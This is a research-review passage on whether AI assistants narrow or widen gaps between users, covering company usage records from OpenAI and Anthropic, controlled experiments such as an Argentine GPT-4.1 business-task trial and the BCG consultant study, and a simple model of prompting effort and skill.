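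Reasoning tokens are also a poor measure of productivity. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticises OpenAI for equating token use with productivity, and points out that OpenAI would gain most from heavier use. A user who asks a hard question five times because the answers are wrong uses more reasoning tokens than one who gets a correct answer the first time. The figures are good evidence that use is very uneven among people who already have access, but they do not show how uneven the benefits are.

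Use tends to grow with time. Six months after signing up, users sent 50 per cent more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The count of tasks can only go up, because it includes everything a user has ever tried. The sample covers accounts opened from mid-October 2025 and tracks activity to the end of May 2026, so the six-month figures include only people who joined before December. OpenAI also improved its models during those months, which may have encouraged people to use them more.

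### Do people get better with practice?

The best-known evidence on practice comes from *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), a March report on a million conversations from 5 to 12 February. The conversations came from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, and from the interface developers use to build Claude into their own products. Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else, including some who had joined the day before.

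People who had used Claude longer were 7 percentage points more likely to use it for work, and their tasks required more education. They were also 8.7 points less likely to just give Claude an instruction, and they more often went back and forth with it to improve a result, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

Anthropic next asked whether experienced users got better results. Claude read each anonymised conversation and judged whether it had succeeded. Experienced users succeeded more often in a simple comparison, but they might just bring tasks that Claude is good at. Anthropic therefore compared people within the same narrow type of request, such as valuing a specific company. Finally, it also adjusted for the model, the user's country, and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal reasons.

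| What the comparison holds equal | Experienced users' lead in success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 5 percentage points |
| Type of task | About 3 points |
| Type of task, model, purpose and country | About 4 points |

Anthropic suggests that six months of practice may make people better at getting what they want from AI. Its other two explanations are that early adopters may have been more technical from the start, and that people who got poor results may have left, leaving only the more successful ones among long-standing users.

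Dropouts alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half succeed in 70 per cent of their conversations and half in 50 per cent, so the average is 60 per cent. If half of the weaker group quits within six months, the average among those who remain rises to about 63 per cent, even though nobody has learned anything.

The adjustments do not settle whether people learn to use AI better over time, because they compare similar tasks, not similar people. A financial analyst and a student may both ask Claude to value a company, and the analyst will probably do better on both the first day and the two-hundredth. Separating learning from the other explanations requires following the same people from the day they sign up, including those who leave. OpenAI's six-month figures compare users with their own earlier behaviour, but they measure how much people use ChatGPT, not how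 well.

Another problem is that Claude judges success from the conversation alone, so it cannot know whether a spreadsheet worked or a client accepted a letter. It can easily recognise success when an experienced user states a clear goal and confirms that the answer was right, but it may record a failure when a newcomer gets a good answer and leaves without saying so. If Claude misjudges newcomers more often, part of the gap is measurement error. Anthropic's January 2026 estimate of AI's effect on productivity uses the same measure of success.

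The early adopters' lead is also small, at about four more successful conversations in every hundred. Differences in how much people use AI are far larger, though messages are a crude measure of use. Anthropic warns that the early adopters' advantage could deepen inequality in the labour market, but whether it does depends on where the advantage comes from. Today's newcomers may catch up in six months or so if it comes from practice, but more practice for everyone would not close the gap if the early adopters were simply more capable.

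Anthropic (2026) published another edition in June. Its main text did not repeat the test of experience against success, but the edition linked a survey of about 9,700 users to their conversations. Sixty-eight per cent said they learned more with AI, and those who handed over whole tasks were as likely to say so as those who worked step by step with Claude. These are self-reports, and Anthropic accepts that skills can decline even when people feel they are learning. About 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American employees, and only 12 per cent were women.

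### Is use spreading to lower-paid work?

Anthropic estimates the value of a task from the average hourly wage of the American workers who normally do it. On Claude.ai, the average value fell from $49.30 in November 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026. Most of the fall came from people asking simple questions more often, about topics such as sport and the weather, and from programmers moving some of their work from the chatbot to Claude Code, which Anthropic counts separately. The fall therefore mostly does not reflect a move towards lower-paid work.

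Personal conversations rose from 35 to 42 per cent of the total over the same three months, partly because coursework fell while students in some countries were on holiday. Anthropic also reports that a wave of new, more casual users began to arrive around February, and in June it found that the newest users brought tasks associated with lower wages.

The average is based on the wage associated with each task, not the user's own wage, so a surgeon who asks for the football results lowers it. The decline therefore shows that Claude's users now ask for a broader mix of things, but it is weak evidence that lower-paid workers are using AI more in their jobs.

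In June, Anthropic divided work conversations into three groups by the wage attached to the task. Conversations in the top group used about twice as many tokens as those in the bottom group, partly because users took 1.53 times as many turns and partly because Claude wrote more in each turn. If more tokens bring better results, AI currently adds most to work that already pays well. But the extra tokens may equally mean that the higher-paid tasks are longer.

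### Are the gaps between countries closing?

Whether AI use is becoming more evenly spread depends on the company and the measure. In Anthropic's data, the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48 per cent of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45 per cent. Within the United States, the gaps between states were still narrowing, but more slowly. Anthropic now expects use per person to be about equal across states in five to nine years, up from its earlier estimate of two to five.

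OpenAI's figures are more encouraging. Since July 2023, the number of weekly ChatGPT users has grown fastest in percentage terms in Africa and Asia and in countries with low scores for income, health and education. In the first quarter of 2026, the Dominican Republic rose from 53rd to 44th in messages per person and Tanzania from 102nd to 96th. In the second quarter, Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose the most.

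As with the clerks' claims, a country whose use grows faster in percentage terms can still fall further behind. Rankings have a similar weakness, since Tanzania could have overtaken six low-use countries without getting any closer to Singapore. OpenAI's figures therefore show that ChatGPT is reaching poorer countries quickly, but not that the gap in use per person is shrinking.

Microsoft figures that Daepp and Slaughter cite suggest that the gap was still growing in the second half of 2025, when adoption rose twice as fast in the Global North (broadly, the rich countries) as in the Global South. This could be consistent with OpenAI's finding, since a small user base can grow quickly in percentage terms while adding fewer people than a large one.

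Among more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT use, the leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens per person as the lagging ones, and OpenAI found that income alone did not explain this difference in depth of use. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* suggests that paying users in India have already closed much of the gap in advanced use. But these users are a small and unusual part of India's population.

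### What people in rich and poor countries ask for

Bing Copilot was free in more than 200 countries, so it is a useful test of what people do with AI when price is not an obstacle. Daepp and Slaughter sampled up to 250 users in each country between April and September 2024, or 54,841 people and 686,722 conversations in total. They included only people with at least five conversations, so the results describe regular early users.

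Schooling was the main use for most users in two-thirds of the countries, and it was more common in poorer countries. Its correlation with national income was −0.64, where −1 would mean that the two always move in opposite directions. Paid work was also somewhat more common in poorer countries (−0.38), while leisure was more common in richer ones (0.69). Earlier research on the internet found the opposite pattern, with disadvantaged people spending more of their time on entertainment and less on learning and productive tasks.

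People in poor countries may be using AI to make up for a lack of teachers, but Daepp and Slaughter raise a less hopeful possibility, that students adopt AI first everywhere and poor countries are at an earlier stage. Richer users may also have done their work on paid services and used the free one for schoolwork and leisure. Anthropic's data give some support to the idea that the stage of adoption matters. Use of Claude is more complex in some poorer countries than in richer ones, probably because most users there are still technical early adopters.

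Language was a barrier even though the service was free. In Asia and Africa, English was much more common in conversations with the AI than in the population. People rarely used other languages unless AI models scored about 65 per cent or more in them on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. The average score was 64.6 per cent for languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1 for those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3 for African ones. The service would have worked much better for a Tanzanian shopkeeper who speaks English than for one who speaks only Swahili.

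Models have improved in many languages since 2024. More than half of active ChatGPT users now write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's June figures. That is good evidence that the language barrier has fallen, but the most common of these languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, which all have far more speakers online than most African languages.

### Where conversations go wrong

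Shao and colleagues analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai from 25 April to 9 May 2026. The sample included free and paid accounts but not Claude Code or Anthropic's other tools for longer tasks. About a third of the conversations involved no task that the researchers could rate. Of the rest, 56 per cent concerned something hard to undo, visible to outsiders or otherwise serious if done wrong, such as a contract or a financial decision.

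People took more care when the stakes were higher. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for the most serious ones, and the share of users who accepted the answer unchanged fell from 21 to 13 per cent. But most people still began with a vague request and asked for everything at once.

Something slowed or blocked the user in 49.7 per cent of conversations. The model alone caused the problem in 38.6 per cent of these cases, usually because it could not do what the user wanted. The user alone caused it in 19.4 per cent, nearly always by leaving something important out of the request. Both contributed in the remaining 42 per cent, for example when a vague request led the model to misinterpret it.

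When a problem arose in a conversation, users tried to fix it 78.7 per cent of the time. When they challenged the model's reasoning, the difficulty led to something useful, such as a clearer request or a better understanding, in 81.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.8 per cent when they corrected a factual error. Rewording the request was less reliable and led nowhere in 19.8 per cent of cases.

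A user has to notice a factual error before correcting it. A claims clerk who knows the policy will see that a draft quotes the wrong clause, while a new colleague may send it. People who already know the subject can therefore get more conversations back on track after an error, which supports skill amplification but does not prove it. People probably challenge Claude mostly when they are confident they are right, so telling a novice to challenge it more often might not work as well. The data may also not show a problem when a novice accepts a wrong answer.

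Shao and colleagues also compared 19 countries. In countries whose governments scored higher on an index of readiness for AI, users more often asked Claude to explain its answers and less often used them unchanged. Claude taught about as much in every country, so the difference came from the users. But the comparison covers only 19 countries and the index rates governments, so the pattern may reflect differences in wealth, schooling or the kinds of people who use Claude.

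### What the records leave out

Each company has records only of its own customers, and what customers use AI for varies a great deal between companies. Programming accounted for 4.2 per cent of ChatGPT messages in the study by Chatterji and colleagues, compared with 33 per cent of work-related conversations in an earlier study of Claude. Even if every programming message on ChatGPT had been for work, programming would have made up only about 16 per cent of work messages there. Someone who uses Microsoft Copilot at the office and ChatGPT only for recipes at home appears in OpenAI's data as someone who never uses AI for work.

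The records cover only people who have signed up, so they cannot explain why others do not. Surveys are better for that and for measuring gaps in adoption by income and education, because AI companies do not know what most of their users earn.

Outside researchers depend on the companies for access. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a 2026 pilot in which Anthropic let three independent groups design their own studies, but collected the data itself and shared only aggregate results. Public collections of conversations are open to anyone, but they contain more casual use. Shao and colleagues received only totals for clusters of conversations, so they could not follow individual conversations.

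No AI company measures what its users produce. If an insurance clerk asks ChatGPT to draft a letter, the record shows the request and the draft, but not whether she sent it, how long she spent checking it or whether she settled another claim in the time she saved. A long conversation may mean that she is doing ambitious work with AI or that ChatGPT keeps getting the letter wrong.

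## Experiments that give everyone the same tool and task

AI companies' records stop once the tool has produced a draft, so researchers use experiments to find out whether the draft was any good and how well the user would have done alone. They set two groups the same task, give one group an AI tool, and mark the work both groups hand in.

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far of whether AI helps less-educated people catch up. Between September and November 2025, they gave 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 a business problem. Each participant read an email from an imaginary boss at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, with an attached report containing text, a chart and a table. They had to diagnose the problem by answering three questions and propose a remedy.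 The report held everything they needed, so knowing the trade gave little advantage. The best answers earned supermarket gift cards worth about $18, more than 15 hours' pay at the Argentine minimum wage.

Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI help. Of those who finished, 562 had a short tutorial and an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in a chat window already loaded with the report, and 612 worked alone. The less-educated group had gone no further than secondary school or had completed less than half of a degree or college course. The more-educated group had completed more than half of one, and most had graduated.

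| Outcome | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score without AI | 0 | 0.55 SD | 0.55 SD |
| Overall score with AI | 1.24 SD | 1.38 SD | 0.14 SD |
| Found the root cause without AI | 49.5% | 64.7% | 15.2 points |
| Found the root cause with AI | 84.1% | 88.1% | 4.0 points |
| Time taken without AI | 10.7 minutes | 10.4 minutes | 0.3 minutes |
| Time taken with AI | 9.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes | 0.8 minutes |

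Overall scores are measured in standard deviations (SD) of the scores of less-educated people working without AI, whose average is set to zero. AI raised the scores of less-educated people by 1.242 SD and those of more-educated people by 0.834 SD, so the gap between them fell by three-quarters, from 0.548 to 0.139 SD. The remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance. Less-educated people with AI scored far higher than more-educated people without it.

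These are the effects of *offering* the assistant. Sixteen per cent of the people who had it didn't use it, and about 13 per cent of those without it seem to have used some other AI against the rules. For people who used AI because they received the assistant, the effect was roughly 1.8 SD for the less educated and 1.2 SD for the more educated, estimated by dividing each gain by the difference in AI use between people with and without the assistant.

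An AI model, GPT-5 mini, marked the answers and might have favoured AI-written prose. To check, Cruces and colleagues had two economics students mark a tenth of the answers by hand, without telling them who had used AI or that there were two education groups. The correlations between the students' marks and the model's were all above 0.9.

### What people kept when the assistant was gone

Right after the task, everyone answered a few more questions without AI. The boss, who hadn't yet read the email, asked what the root cause was, and two multiple-choice questions tested what participants remembered and understood of the report. Less-educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.171 SD higher than those who hadn't. Among more-educated people, the difference was 0.071 SD, which could be due to chance.

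In other experiments that Cruces and colleagues cite, people who had relied on AI did worse once they lost access to it. Neither group did worse here, which is encouraging. But the whole gain came from the open question about the root cause. On the multiple-choice questions, people who had used the assistant scored slightly lower than those who hadn't, though the difference could be due to chance. Someone could answer the open question by remembering what the assistant had written a few minutes earlier, so the result shows only that some participants had read and understood the answer they sent, not that they had learned to diagnose a business.

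Cruces and colleagues then divided the people who had the assistant into four groups, by whether they spent more or less time on the task than the median participant and whether they asked for help with more or fewer parts of it.

| Time on task | Help from AI | Score on the task | Score afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | More | 1.88 SD | 0.73 SD |
| Less | More | 1.97 SD | 0.07 SD |
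| More | Less | 0.93 SD | 0.49 SD |
| Less | Less | 0.55 SD | −0.15 SD |

Among people who got a lot of help, those who hurried sent emails as good as those sent by people who took longer, but they scored far lower on the questions that came immediately afterward.

Participants chose how long to spend, however, so this part of the study is not an experiment. Conscientious people probably take longer and remember more, with or without AI. The pattern held after adjusting for education, age, gender, employment and work experience, but none of these measures motivation. If the pattern does reflect effort, a cheap assistant can hide differences in motivation between workers while they all have access to it.

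### How the two groups used the assistant

The chat logs of the 471 people who used the assistant help to explain why the gap shrank so much. People in both education groups sent about three messages and asked for help with about 61 per cent of the task's parts. The share of parts they asked about was by far the best single predictor of their score, accounting for 42 per cent of the variation among users.

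The groups differed in the details of how they used the assistant. Twenty-two per cent of the more educated planned their requests over several messages, compared with 14 per cent of the less educated. The more educated also gave somewhat more detailed instructions on how to reason, and were less likely to paste the AI's whole answer into their email (60 per cent against 70).

Cruces and colleagues think these habits help to explain the gap that remained. That is plausible for the planning and the instructions, which were both associated with higher scores. It is doubtful for the pasting, because people who pasted the whole answer scored about 0.1 SD higher than people who pasted part of it and mixed in their own words. It is also unclear from the logs where the better habits came from. More educated people were more likely to have used AI before the experiment (77 per cent, against 68 per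 cent of the less educated), so practice may matter as well as schooling.

### Earlier experiments with older models

The idea that AI narrows gaps comes from three studies of much older models, all of people within one occupation or with similar qualifications.

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, gave 453 graduates in professional jobs short writing tasks from their own line of work and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 per cent less time and wrote answers that graders rated 18 per cent higher. The weaker writers gained most. Two weeks later, people who had used ChatGPT in the experiment were twice as likely as the others to be using it in their jobs, and after two months 1.6 times as likely. Telling Danish workers what AI could do had barely changed their behaviour, so a trial run may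 persuade people better than a description. But the experiment took place in early 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old, and far fewer people today have never tried it.

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an assistant based on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2020 and 2021. The assistant suggested replies while agents chatted with customers. According to a summary by Cruces and colleagues, agents resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour on average, and novices and less skilled agents 30 to 34 per cent more, while the most experienced gained little. The employer introduced the tool in stages, without assigning it at random, so the evidence depends on comparing agents who got it earlier and later, but it covers real customers over many months.

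The third and best-known study, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-4 as it was in April 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of them worked through up to 18 tasks to develop a shoe for a neglected market, from listing ideas to writing a press release. In this group, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1 per cent faster and earned marks about a third higher.

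| Study | AI model | People | Average gain | Gain of weaker and stronger performers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | ChatGPT, early 2023 | 453 professionals | 40% less time, 18% higher quality | Largest for weaker writers |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | GPT-3, 2020–21 | 5,172 support agents | 15% more issues resolved an hour | 30–34% for novices and the less skilled, little for the most experienced |
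| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | GPT-4, April 2023 | 385 of the 758 consultants | Quality up by about a third | 43% for the bottom half, 17% for the top half |

The figures of 43 and 17 per cent are weaker evidence that AI narrowed the gap between consultants than they seem. Dell'Acqua and colleagues split the consultants into halves by their marks on a warm-up task, then compared each half's marks with AI against those same warm-up marks. Some consultants were in the bottom half because they did unusually badly on the warm-up, and they would probably have done better the second time without AI. Others did well on the warm-up by luck and would have slipped back. The gap between the halves would therefore have narrowed anyway, and only a comparison with equally ranked consultants who had no AI could show how much of the narrowing AI caused.

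GPT-4 raised the consultants' marks a great deal, but there is also little sign that it narrowed the spread between them. The standard deviation was 0.45 points on a ten-point scale without AI and 0.61 with GPT-4, or 0.52 among consultants who had also received a lesson in prompting.

The other 373 consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet suggested one answer, but details in interviews with the company's staff showed that it was wrong. Without AI, 84 per cent of consultants got it right, compared with 71 per cent with GPT-4 and 60 per cent with GPT-4 plus the prompting lesson. The consultants who used AI also made a more persuasive case, even when they were wrong. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it harms a "jagged frontier", because people cannot tell from a task's difficulty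 which side it is on. They tested only one task where AI did harm, and a 2026 model might well interpret the interviews correctly.

### Why weaker performers often gain more

In the Argentine experiment, GPT-4.1 could structure a problem and write formally, which the less educated had less practice doing. The more educated could already do much of this themselves, and education hardly affects the result when two people paste in the same AI's answer. The education gap fell from 0.50 to 0.12 SD in writing marks and from 0.53 to 0.14 SD in content marks, so the assistant helped with the substance of people's answers as well as their prose.

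AI can also pass experts' habits on to novices. The support agents' tool was trained on the firm's past conversations, and its developer had marked which ones came from top performers, so its suggestions to new agents resembled what a good colleague would have written. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that weaker agents began to word their messages more like stronger agents did. Top agents had the least to learn from the tool because it had copied their habits.

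Strong performers may have less room to improve. In the Argentine experiment, 50.5 per cent of the less educated and 35.3 per cent of the more educated failed to find the root cause without AI. The assistant eliminated 69 per cent of these failures in one group and 66 per cent in the other, so the gap shrank mainly because the less educated had more failures to eliminate. Strong performers sometimes do worse with AI. In a study of law exams by Choi and Schwarcz, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite, the weakest students improved greatly with AI and the strongest did worse.

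### Do score ceilings create the effect?

A correct diagnosis can't be made more correct, so people who already get it right have no room to improve. Marking can also create a ceiling that doesn't exist in the work. If the best answers all get ten out of ten, the marks don't show any differences between them, and the stronger group appears to have gained less than it did.

In the Argentine experiment, about 13 per cent of the less educated and 21 per cent of the more educated who had the assistant scored between 9.75 and 10. The maximum score therefore limited a larger share of the more educated, which must explain some of the narrowing of the gap between the groups. A rough calculation suggests that it explains only a small part. If every top scorer would have gained the same number of extra marks on a longer scale, each would need about 5 SD more to restore the original gap, four times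 the assistant's whole effect on the less educated. Even if only the more-educated top scorers would have scored higher, each would need about 2 SD more.

Cruces and colleagues also checked this with a scoring method that has no top mark. An independent researcher compared the answers in pairs and ranked them with the Elo system used to rate chess players. The assistant still narrowed the education gap by a similar amount.

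Neither calculation can correct for the limit that the task itself puts on performance. Most people finished in about ten minutes, and a short email to a boss about a café leaves little room to do better. On a problem that took a week, more educated people might have found uses for the assistant that the email didn't allow.

### Studies in which the gap stayed open

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, tested whether ChatGPT narrows performance gaps across the British workforce and found no narrowing between education groups. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 adults, encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest to use no AI. Participants had to improve a rude and badly spelt email, judge how persuasive two essays on universal basic income were, and answer questions about a difficult text from a law school admission test.

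ChatGPT raised marks by 0.61 standard deviations for the email, 0.41 for the essays and 0.92 for the law school text. People with and without degrees gained about the same amount, but the gap between young and old grew. Without AI, people aged 35 or under scored little or no higher than those over 50. With ChatGPT, they scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale.

The British and Argentine results may differ partly because the British sample had little gap between graduates and less-educated people to close. Graduates in that sample scored higher on all three tasks, but the difference was clear only on the law school text. For the Argentine experiment, Cruces and colleagues deliberately designed a problem that less-educated people would find harder. This can't fully explain the difference in results, though, because the gap on the law school text didn't close either.

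The participants also differed. All of the British participants already had a ChatGPT account, compared with fewer than one in six people in a YouGov poll that spring. People without a degree who had signed up within months of the launch were probably unusually curious or good with computers, so Haslberger and colleagues compared graduates with a select group of non-graduates. The British participants also had to give ChatGPT the material themselves, whereas the Argentine assistant already had the report. That difference may be enough to make the benefit depend on know-how.

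The second contrary result comes from IG Group, a British financial trading company. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could let staff do the work of another occupation. Participants had to outline and then write an article for IG's website, a job that web analysts normally do. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) reports that 12 web analysts, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists took part in 2024. Some had IG's own AI tools.

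| Group, with AI | Mark for the outline (out of 5) | Mark for the article (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, the web analysts, the marketing staff, and the software developers and data scientists were all equally good at outlines. The marketing staff also matched the web analysts on the article, but the software developers and data scientists stayed about 13 per cent behind. Everyone saved time, with outlines taking 23 minutes instead of 63 and articles 22 minutes instead of 87.

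*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) explains the difference through interviews with the participants. The technology staff were used to writing documentation, which should be short and direct. They cut the AI's drafts below the length that search engines favour and deleted the invitations to customers, which they thought pointless. One data scientist, who had never written such an article, said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" A novice can check an outline because it follows a template, but a finished article depends on many small judgements about the reader.

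In Argentina, people who pasted the whole answer did well, while some of IG's technology staff seem to have lost marks by trying to improve the AI's draft. Knowledge of the subject may matter most once people start to change what the AI gives them. But IG had only 12 web analysts, split between those with AI and those without, so one or two poor articles could noticeably move the average. The interviews can suggest a cause but are weak proof of one.

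### Why AI can narrow a gap and later widen it

In Benzell and Myers's model (*Automation Experiments and Inequality*, 2026), AI can either reduce or increase inequality. A worker's output depends on several tasks. Workers differ in their skill at each task, and they either do each task themselves or hand it to the AI. The effect on inequality depends on whether people who are good at one task are also good at the others, and on how good the AI is compared with the workers. In many of the cases they study, inequality first falls and then rises as the AI improves.

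In an invented example, insurance clerks draft letters and judge claims, and each clerk's output is their drafting skill multiplied by their judgement. The AI can draft letters but can't judge claims, and clerks use it whenever it drafts better than they do.

| AI's drafting skill | Weak at both (2 × 2) | Strong at both (4 × 3) | Good drafter, poor judge (4 × 2) | Poor drafter, good judge (2 × 3) |
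|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

While the AI drafts no better than the clerk who is strong at both tasks, that clerk gains nothing from it. The clerk who is weak at both does gain, so the gap between them shrinks from 8 to 4. Once the AI drafts better than either of them, both use it, and the gap grows to 10 because good judgement is worth more when the letters are better. The ratio between their results falls from 3 to 1.5 in the first stage and stays there in the second.

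AI reverses the order of the other two clerks. The good drafter starts 2 ahead, loses the lead when the AI reaches a skill of 3, and ends up 10 behind the clerk with better judgement, because AI has made drafting easy.

An experiment with one model measures only one row of this table. GPT-4.1 may have been good enough to help the less-educated Argentines but not good enough to do much for the rest. A better model could narrow the gap between them further or widen it again, depending on which skills people still need to supply. Stronger debaters gained more from AI than weaker ones in a university competition that Cruces and colleagues cite, and stronger business owners gained more than weaker ones in the Kenyan trial. GPT-4.1 is now several generations behind the model that free ChatGPT users have, and Cruces and colleagues warn that their result may shrink or reverse as AI improves.

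### What a set task leaves out

In every experiment here except the rollout to support agents, researchers chose the task, supplied or prescribed the tool, and usually paid people to concentrate. The results are therefore estimates of *potential* gains.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the task. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested their shoe tasks beforehand to make sure GPT-4 could do them, and designed the brand question so that GPT-4 would struggle with it. The same consulting firm could therefore report a large gain or a large loss depending on the task chosen, and a real working week mixes both kinds of work in unknown proportions. Cruces and colleagues expect AI to narrow the gaps between workers less, or even widen them, in work that depends on dealing with other people.

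Incentives to be careful also matter. The Argentine participants competed for prizes, and about a third of those who started dropped out. Those who stayed were willing to write a careful email to an imaginary boss, so they were probably more motivated than most people with the same education. At Boston Consulting Group, consultants' performance in the experiment could affect their bonuses. An employee on an ordinary workday has less reason to read the AI's answer before sending it, and the Argentine results suggest that people who don't read it keep almost none of the gain.

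Set tasks also leave out pass-through, such as whether IG would publish more articles because each one took 65 minutes less to write.

Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that these experiments hold the set of tasks fixed. Because they compare people doing the same thing, they reveal little about inequality between occupations, or between juniors and seniors who normally do different work. They also mostly capture the effects of AI that helps workers, and provide less evidence about AI that replaces them. If the model in the clerks' example became better than either clerk at judging claims, both could hand everything over to it and the gap between them would vanish, but the insurer might no longer need them.

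Of the features of these experiments, supplying the tool probably exaggerates AI's equalising effect the most. Eighty-one per cent of the less-educated Argentines used an assistant that was already open on their screen, and nearly all the consultants given GPT-4 used it. Outside the laboratory, less-educated people use AI much less. In the American household survey of June 2025, the rates were 46 per cent for people with only a high-school diploma and 75 per cent for those with a bachelor's degree. If the Argentine groups had used the assistant at those rates, with gains of 1.8 SD for less-educated users and 1.2 SD for more-educated users (both rough estimates) and none for non-users, the education gap would have been about 0.6 SD, slightly wider than the 0.55 SD without AI. This calculation is only an illustration, because the household figures overstate individual use and come from another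 country, but it shows that an assistant can help less-educated users most without narrowing the gap.

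## Tests of how much skill in using AI matters

Some people get much better work than others out of the same AI assistant, partly because of how they instruct it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much these instructions matter in an experiment with 1,893 people in December 2023.

Jahani and colleagues showed each participant a picture and asked them to reproduce it by describing it in words to an image generator. Participants had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. They earned $4, plus another $8 if their best picture ranked in the top fifth. Each person was randomly given DALL-E 2, an older OpenAI model, or one of two versions of its successor, DALL-E 3. The plain version used people's prompts almost exactly as they wrote them. In the rewriting version, GPT-4 changed each prompt before the image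 model received it, and users were not told. Software then scored how closely each picture resembled the target.

People with the plain version of DALL-E 3 came 0.19 SD closer to the target than people with DALL-E 2, and their prompts were 24 per cent longer. The longer prompts had the same share of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding.

### Separating the model from the prompts

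The better pictures could have come from the better model or from the longer prompts. To find out, Jahani and colleagues reran everyone's prompts on both models.

| Who wrote the prompts | Model that drew the pictures | Gain in similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | DALL-E 2 | 0 (starting point) |
| DALL-E 2 users | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 (could be chance) |

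Running DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 raised their scores by 0.0084, which is 51 per cent of the total improvement. The rest came from differences between the two groups' prompts, measured by running both sets on DALL-E 3. The longer prompts helped little on DALL-E 2, which could not follow the extra detail. How well a prompt works therefore depends on the model, and people have to learn what each new model responds to. These participants did so by trial and error within about 20 minutes.

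The split into halves is imprecise. The model's share comes from running identical prompts twice, but the prompting share comes from comparing different people, which adds a lot of noise. The reported p-value implies that the gain from prompting could plausibly lie between about 0.001 and 0.015, so its true share could be far below or far above half. Scoring the same pictures in two other ways gives prompting's share as 45 and 56 per cent.

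Having GPT-4 automatically rewrite people's prompts erased 58 per cent of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2. People whose prompts were rewritten beat DALL-E 2 users by only 0.0069, slightly less than the gain from running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts unchanged on DALL-E 3. GPT-4 often added details or altered the meaning. It had not seen the target picture, so it could make a prompt more elaborate but not more accurate.

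Software has become better at writing prompts since 2023. *RLPE* (2026) describes a model trained to write prompts for other models. It improved the results of systems six times larger than the one it had practised with. But those tests used set benchmark tasks, whereas someone using AI to make a picture still has to say what it should show.

Participants who counted critical thinking among their job skills did better at this task on average, while frequent programmers and people who used generative AI more did worse. Successful participants tended to keep a prompt and refine it, and moderate changes after a poor attempt worked better than starting again. These are correlations from one unusual task, but they give reason to doubt that heavy users are always skilled.

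### A formula for the gap between users

Jahani and colleagues also describe a user's choice of how hard to try with a simple formula. Let θ (theta) be the AI model's capacity to turn a prompt into what the user wants, and s the user's skill at writing prompts. Both lie between 0 and 1. If the user puts in effort x, the quality of the result is

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Quality is zero without effort and approaches 1 as effort grows, but each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. Effort also has a cost, k per unit, in time or tedium. The user picks the effort that makes Q − kx as large as possible, which is the point where one more unit would add exactly k to quality:

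x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

Substituting this into the first formula gives the quality the user ends up with:

Q* = 1 − k/(θs)

The formula applies only when θs is greater than k. Below that, even the first unit of effort isn't worthwhile and the person doesn't use the tool, so low skill can show up as low adoption.

Suppose two users have skills of 0.25 and 0.5, and effort costs 0.05 a unit.

| Case | Quality, weaker user | Quality, stronger user | Gap | Effort, weaker user | Effort, stronger user |
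|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5, k = 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| Better model: θ = 1, k = 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Cheaper effort: θ = 0.5, k = 0.025 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 12.9 | 9.2 |

Doubling the model's capacity (θ) halves the gap between the two users. If the model stays fixed, only more skill or a lower cost of effort (k) can narrow the gap. Halving k improves quality as much as doubling θ, because only the ratio of k to θ matters. An employer could lower k by loading the right documents into the assistant in advance, as Cruces and colleagues did for their Argentine participants. Training that raised the weaker user's skill from 0.25 to 0.4 would cut the gap from 0.2 to 0.05 with the same model and the same k.

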